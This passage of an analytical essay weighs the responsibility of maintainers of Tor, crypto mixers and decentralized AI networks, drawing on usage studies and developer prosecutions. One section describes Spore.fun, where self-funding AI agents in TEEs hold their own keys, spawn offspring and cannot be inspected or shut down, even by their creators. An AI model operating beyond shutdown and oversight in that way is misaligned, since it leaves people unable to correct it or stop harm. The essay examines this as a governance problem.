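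Moore and Rid used a program to collect onion sites over five weeks and find out what they contained. Motherboard's *Study claims dark web sites are most commonly used for crime* reports that they found 5,205 live sites and could classify 2,723 of them, of which 1,547 (57%) hosted illicit material. That is only 30% of all the live sites, but nobody knows how many of the unclassified sites were illicit.

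Relay operators and other readers disagreed about the study. Ungothep (2016), in a mailing-list message also titled *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, mocked it for taking addresses from public indexes and for having ten illicit categories but only one for everything else. The number of categories doesn't matter much, since ten small groups can add up to the same total as one large one. The choice of addresses is a more serious problem, because public indexes list sites whose operators want visitors and miss private uses such as chat programs that give each user an onion address. One of the developers Collier interviewed said that most onion services were temporary and ran in the background.

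Another reader, eliaz (2016), in *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, had run a Tor bridge and found the study "extremely useful". He had never quite believed that Tor's good users outnumbered the bad. Some researchers had already opposed onion services. A 2013 analysis, cited in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, found child abuse material on 206 of 1,171 onion services and concluded that onion services should not be developed further.

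Every count of sites gives a page nobody visits the same weight as a busy forum. The Carlos III University of Madrid's *Spanish researchers conduct the largest ever survey of the tor network* found that many sites are also copies or disappear quickly. Mascherari Press' *OnionScan Report* (2016) discusses another company's list of 29,532 sites, fewer than half of which were online consistently enough to analyse. A survey that included the fraudulent addresses from Operation Alice could have counted one man's scam as tens of thousands of abuse sites.

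#### Counting users

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately*, used data collected from guard relays for most of 2019 to compare the share of users who connected to onion services with the share who visited ordinary websites. They treated connecting to onion services as a sign of potentially harmful use because earlier research had found that much of the traffic to these services went to drug markets and abuse sites.

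On an average day, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries rated "free" and 4.8% in those rated "not free". Jardine and colleagues conclude that free countries, which host most of Tor's relays and the Tor Project, probably suffer a disproportionate share of the harm.

Lindner's blog post *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* compares how people use Tor in different countries. Tor has many users in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and a somewhat larger share of them visit onion services than in other countries with heavy use. In Iran, Russia and China, a larger share use Tor to reach ordinary websites. Some small, free countries, including New Zealand and Liechtenstein, have unusually high shares of onion service users but few Tor users overall.

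These small countries could affect the 6.7% figure. Jardine and colleagues describe it as the share on "an average country/day", which suggests that they averaged across countries. If so, a country with a few thousand users could count as much as one with hundreds of thousands, and the share of all Tor users worldwide could be different.

Isabela Bagueros, then the Tor Project's executive director, objected that the study treated all onion services as illicit and all ordinary websites as licit. She pointed out that Facebook and news organisations such as the BBC and The New York Times ran onion services. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to call 6.7% of Tor users criminals, because the study counted reading the BBC's onion site as potentially harmful and guessing passwords through an exit relay as harmless.

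Lindner considers it "willfully naïve" to deny that most onion traffic goes to content that is bad for society, though he acknowledges that some onion services are harmless and some ordinary websites are not. A few respectable onion sites don't disprove his claim, and their operators can close them. In March 2025, Alec Muffett, a security engineer who created a toolkit for setting up onion sites, reported that The New York Times was closing its onion site. The Guardian still had one that August.

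#### Why the figures differ

The available figures describe different things, so they can all be roughly right.

| What researchers count | Figure | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Onion sites | 57% of those Moore and Rid could classify were illicit | What would someone find by browsing an index? |
| Tor users | 6.7% connected to onion services on an average day | How many people go to the part of Tor where illicit sites are common? |
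| Traffic to onion services | 83% went to child abuse sites, in a study cited by Levine and Lynn | Which onion services are busiest? |
| All Tor traffic | 3–6% involved onion services | How much of the relays' capacity do onion services use? |

The last figure comes from an anonymous reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2016), so it is much less reliable than the others.

The 83% figure is a share of visits, not people, so multiplying it by 6.7% does not show that 5.6% of Tor users visit abuse sites. Suppose 100 people use onion services in a day. Ten of them each load pages on an abuse forum 50 times, which makes 500 visits, and the other 90 make a total of 102 visits to other sites. The forum then receives 83% of the visits from 10% of the people. Automated programs that repeatedly open the same sites would distort the figure further.

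A relay operator who wants to know what their bandwidth supports should look at the share of traffic. The share of users is more useful for judging whether Tor as a whole is mostly used for crime, and the best available study suggests it isn't. Neither figure can show whether onion services do more harm than good, because that depends on how serious the harms are and how much lawful users would lose without these services.

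A small percentage can also be many people. Collier puts Tor's daily users at two million, so if 6.7% of them used onion services, that would be 134,000 people a day. Even a small minority of offenders among them could do serious harm. The figures therefore support the Tor Project's defence of anonymous browsing better than its defence of onion services.

### Developers who went to prison

No prosecutor appears to have charged Tor's developers over what its users do. The closest cases involve cryptocurrency mixers, which combine many people's money and pay it out again so that outsiders cannot match senders with recipients. Like Tor, they give privacy to both honest people and criminals.

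Tornado Cash is a mixer made of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a fixed sum and later withdraws it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main programs but continued to run a website that made the mixer easy to use.

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who founded the Bitcoin app Samourai Wallet, ran a central server that brought together users who wanted to mix their coins, and charged for the service. Neither they nor Tornado Cash's developers held users' money.

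| Developer | Charges | Result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexey Pertsev (Tornado Cash) | Money laundering, in the Netherlands | Convicted in May 2024 and sentenced to five years and four months | He appealed and left custody in February 2025; the outcome of the appeal is unclear |
| Roman Storm (Tornado Cash) | Conspiracy to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, in the US | In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the business charge but could not agree on the other two | He asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors could retry the other charges; it is unclear whether either matter is settled |
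| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill (Samourai) | Conspiracy to launder money and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, in the US | Both pleaded guilty to the business charge and received five and four years in November 2025 | Both sentences run beyond 2026, unless the men have won early release or clemency |

Pertsev argued that he had helped write a tool and could not control who used it. The Dutch judges rejected this argument, partly because the developers had built a system that hid the origin of money effectively and had not added safeguards against criminal use. Tor's maintainers might find that reasoning alarming, since they also deliberately built a system that cannot identify its users.

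But mixers differ from Tor in ways that limit the comparison. Money laundering consists largely of hiding where criminal money came from, so a mixer launders money whenever someone puts stolen funds into it. Tor hides internet addresses, which is not a crime in most countries. It is also free to use, and most of its users visit ordinary websites.

The American cases depended on more than publishing code. Prosecutors said that Storm helped run Tornado Cash as a business, made millions from it and continued after learning that North Korean hackers were using it. His defenders reply that nobody can be in the business of transmitting money they never control. This objection is serious, and the verdict on one charge does not settle it for every developer of similar software.

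Samourai's founders were in a weaker position. They earned fees from the mixing and could have stopped it by turning off their server. They had also encouraged misuse. In a private message, Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill recommended the service to someone on a dark web forum who wanted to clean dirty coins. Those messages were much the same kind of evidence as William Weber's chat logs in Austria.

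Running Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, was even less like publishing code, because customers handed their money to the service. A US appeals court has upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The judges found that the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable enough. His appeal therefore does little to clarify what the law requires of someone who only writes software.

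In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. That should reassure people who publish software but don't run any services. But another administration could change this policy, and prosecutors and developers may disagree about what counts as ill intent.

These cases also depended on financial laws, such as money transmitter licensing, that have no equivalent for inference. Still, the distinction between publishing code and running a paid service applies to AI networks. Someone who releases the software that workers run and then leaves is close to a pure publisher, while a company that operates the gateway, chooses the models and charges for every token is running a paid service, even if strangers own all the machines.

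### When there is nobody to punish

Hu and Rong use Pertsev's case to argue that punishing people may not be enough to govern decentralized AI. Laws and regulations usually work by telling someone what to do and punishing them if they refuse. This requires that the authorities can identify a person or company, detect the behaviour, and have jurisdiction over whoever is responsible, and that someone can change what the system does.

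Decentralized AI can defeat this approach in two ways. Hu and Rong describe an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible person, and an incapacitation gap, where the authorities know who is responsible but that person can't stop the system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, whose programs continued to move money on Ethereum while Pertsev was in prison.

Hu and Rong's most extreme example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue their own digital currencies and use the income to pay for computing. When an agent's currency becomes valuable enough, the agent creates offspring with slightly different settings. The agents run inside TEEs on other people's machines and hold the keys to their own money. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who started the experiment cannot inspect the agents, take their funds or shut them down.

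Philosophers have debated similar problems for two decades. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think that some harms caused by machines leave nobody to blame, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Hu and Rong go further than the fatalists, because in their extreme cases there may be no human involved. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable when nobody can identify an owner. That might work if a court could seize an agent's money, but the agents on Spore.fun hold theirs in wallets that only they can open.

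#### Rules built into the protocol

Hu and Rong propose building rules into the systems that agents depend on, so that a forbidden action fails instead of leading to punishment later. They compare this to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not a driver knows the law.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, would create public registers of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. An agent that didn't register could not build a reputation or be found by customers through the system. ERC-8183, another draft Ethereum standard, would hold the payment for a job until an evaluator confirmed the result. Developers could add further conditions, such as a rule rejecting agents with poor reputations. Neither standard is mature or widely used.

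These rules could help customers avoid dishonest agents but would do less for victims of misuse. An identity on the register might not lead to a person, so someone harmed by an agent might still have nobody to sue. An evaluator that checks only whether the agent did what the customer ordered would approve a well-written extortion threat. Hu and Rong also acknowledge that agents can avoid the rules by moving to a more permissive system.

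Someone must also write the rules. Hu and Rong set four conditions for doing this fairly: the rule-makers need a legitimate source of authority, people must be able to challenge and change the rules, the public must be able to understand them, and no group should gain arbitrary power over everyone else. They admit no existing proposal meets all four. For example, votes by holders of a digital currency tend to give the richest members the most power.

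Hu and Rong's proposal still leaves maintainers with some responsibility. They argue that governments can reach the people who build the underlying systems, including core maintainers, blockchain communities and the makers of TEE hardware. Regulators may be unable to order an anonymous agent to stop, but they can talk to the company that makes the chip it runs on. If they are right, responsibility moves from the people running an AI system to the people who decide what such systems can do.

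#### How far the argument applies

The Tornado Cash case supports Hu and Rong's argument less clearly than they suggest. They write that punishment had no effect on the running code, which is true of the programs themselves. But they also cite research showing that US sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash, because other companies complied. The authorities made the service much less useful even though they couldn't switch it off. Pertsev's sentence may also discourage other developers.

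The networks that most people can use have even weaker claims to be ungovernable:

- Chutes can suspend customers and stop its central server, so neither gap applies to the service as a whole.
- Whoever runs AI Horde's gateway can stop a user or worker on the official network, but has no control over a separate copy.
- Petals' developers could stop publishing updates and the addresses that help new machines join, but existing workers might continue without them. This is a mild incapacitation gap.
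- The exposed Ollama hosts come closest to an accountability gap, but each still has an owner who could unplug it.

The deflationists are mostly right about networks such as Chutes and AI Horde. Regulators can find a company or a gateway without a new kind of law, although they may need one to decide what it owes victims. Hu and Rong's concern is more convincing for self-funding agents and copies of open-weight models.

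Hu and Rong's argument could also give companies a bad excuse. A company might call its network decentralized and claim that nobody is in charge while still running the server everyone depends on. Hu and Rong also mention the opposite danger, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". When a complex system causes harm, the nearest human may take the blame despite having little control over it. This happens to exit operators when police search their homes because of somebody else's traffic. It could also happen to a worker's owner if investigators can't reach the maintainers.

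### Comparing the maintainers

The table compares Tor, the two mixers and three AI networks on the same four questions. For the Tornado Cash developers, who dispute the case against them, it gives the prosecutors' account.

| Maintainer | Do they know of particular misuse? | Can they stop it? | Do they profit from it? | Have they encouraged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor Project (ordinary browsing) | Rarely | Not without harming other users | No | No |
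| Tor Project (onion services) | Yes, when someone reports a site | Partly, if the directory authorities and relay operators cooperated | No | No |
| Tornado Cash developers | Yes, according to prosecutors | They could change the website but not the main programs | Yes, according to prosecutors | Disputed |
| Samourai's founders | Yes | Yes, by turning off the server | Yes, through fees | Yes |
| Chutes | Sometimes, after a complaint | Yes, by suspending the customer | Yes, if a paying customer is responsible | Its terms forbid illegal use |
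| AI Horde | Sometimes, through its filter or a complaint | Yes, on the official network | No | No, and it bans sexual images of children |
| Petals' developers | Rarely | Only to a limited extent | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Encouragement should count most, because someone who invites a crime has chosen to take part in it. Without encouragement, responsibility should depend mainly on whether someone both knew about the misuse and could have stopped it. It makes little sense to blame Petals' developers for a prompt they never saw and could not have blocked. But a gateway company that ignores a credible report about a customer has chosen to risk letting that customer harm someone else.

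Profit alone doesn't make anyone guilty, since internet providers and phone companies also earn money from criminals. But it affects what people can reasonably expect from those who earn it. A volunteer who reads complaints in the evening may need a week to reply, whereas a company that charges for every token can pay someone to reply sooner. Income also gives a company a reason not to scrutinize a good customer.

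Maintainers who deliberately give up control are harder to judge. Whether their lack of control is a good excuse depends on what users would lose if the maintainers had kept it. The power to identify users would defeat Tor's purpose, because governments could force the Tor Project to use it. The only risk of a block list for onion services would be censorship, so the Tor Project has a weaker, though still reasonable, case for refusing one.

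AI networks can often keep some control with less loss of privacy than Tor can. A gateway can suspend an account without knowing the customer's name, and AI Horde can reject an image request without recording who made it. Maintainers who remove such controls need a better reason than avoiding blame. Keeping customers' medical or legal questions private from the strangers whose computers process them is a good reason to encrypt prompts, but it doesn't justify keeping an account open after its owner has admitted using it for extortion.

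Maintainers who can't control a running system can still change the next version. Ollama's developers cannot switch off a host that someone has exposed to the internet, but they could make future versions require a password before accepting requests from strangers. This wouldn't help machines whose owners never update, and some people would turn it off, but it would protect owners who exposed their machines by mistake, without letting the developers see what people ask their models.
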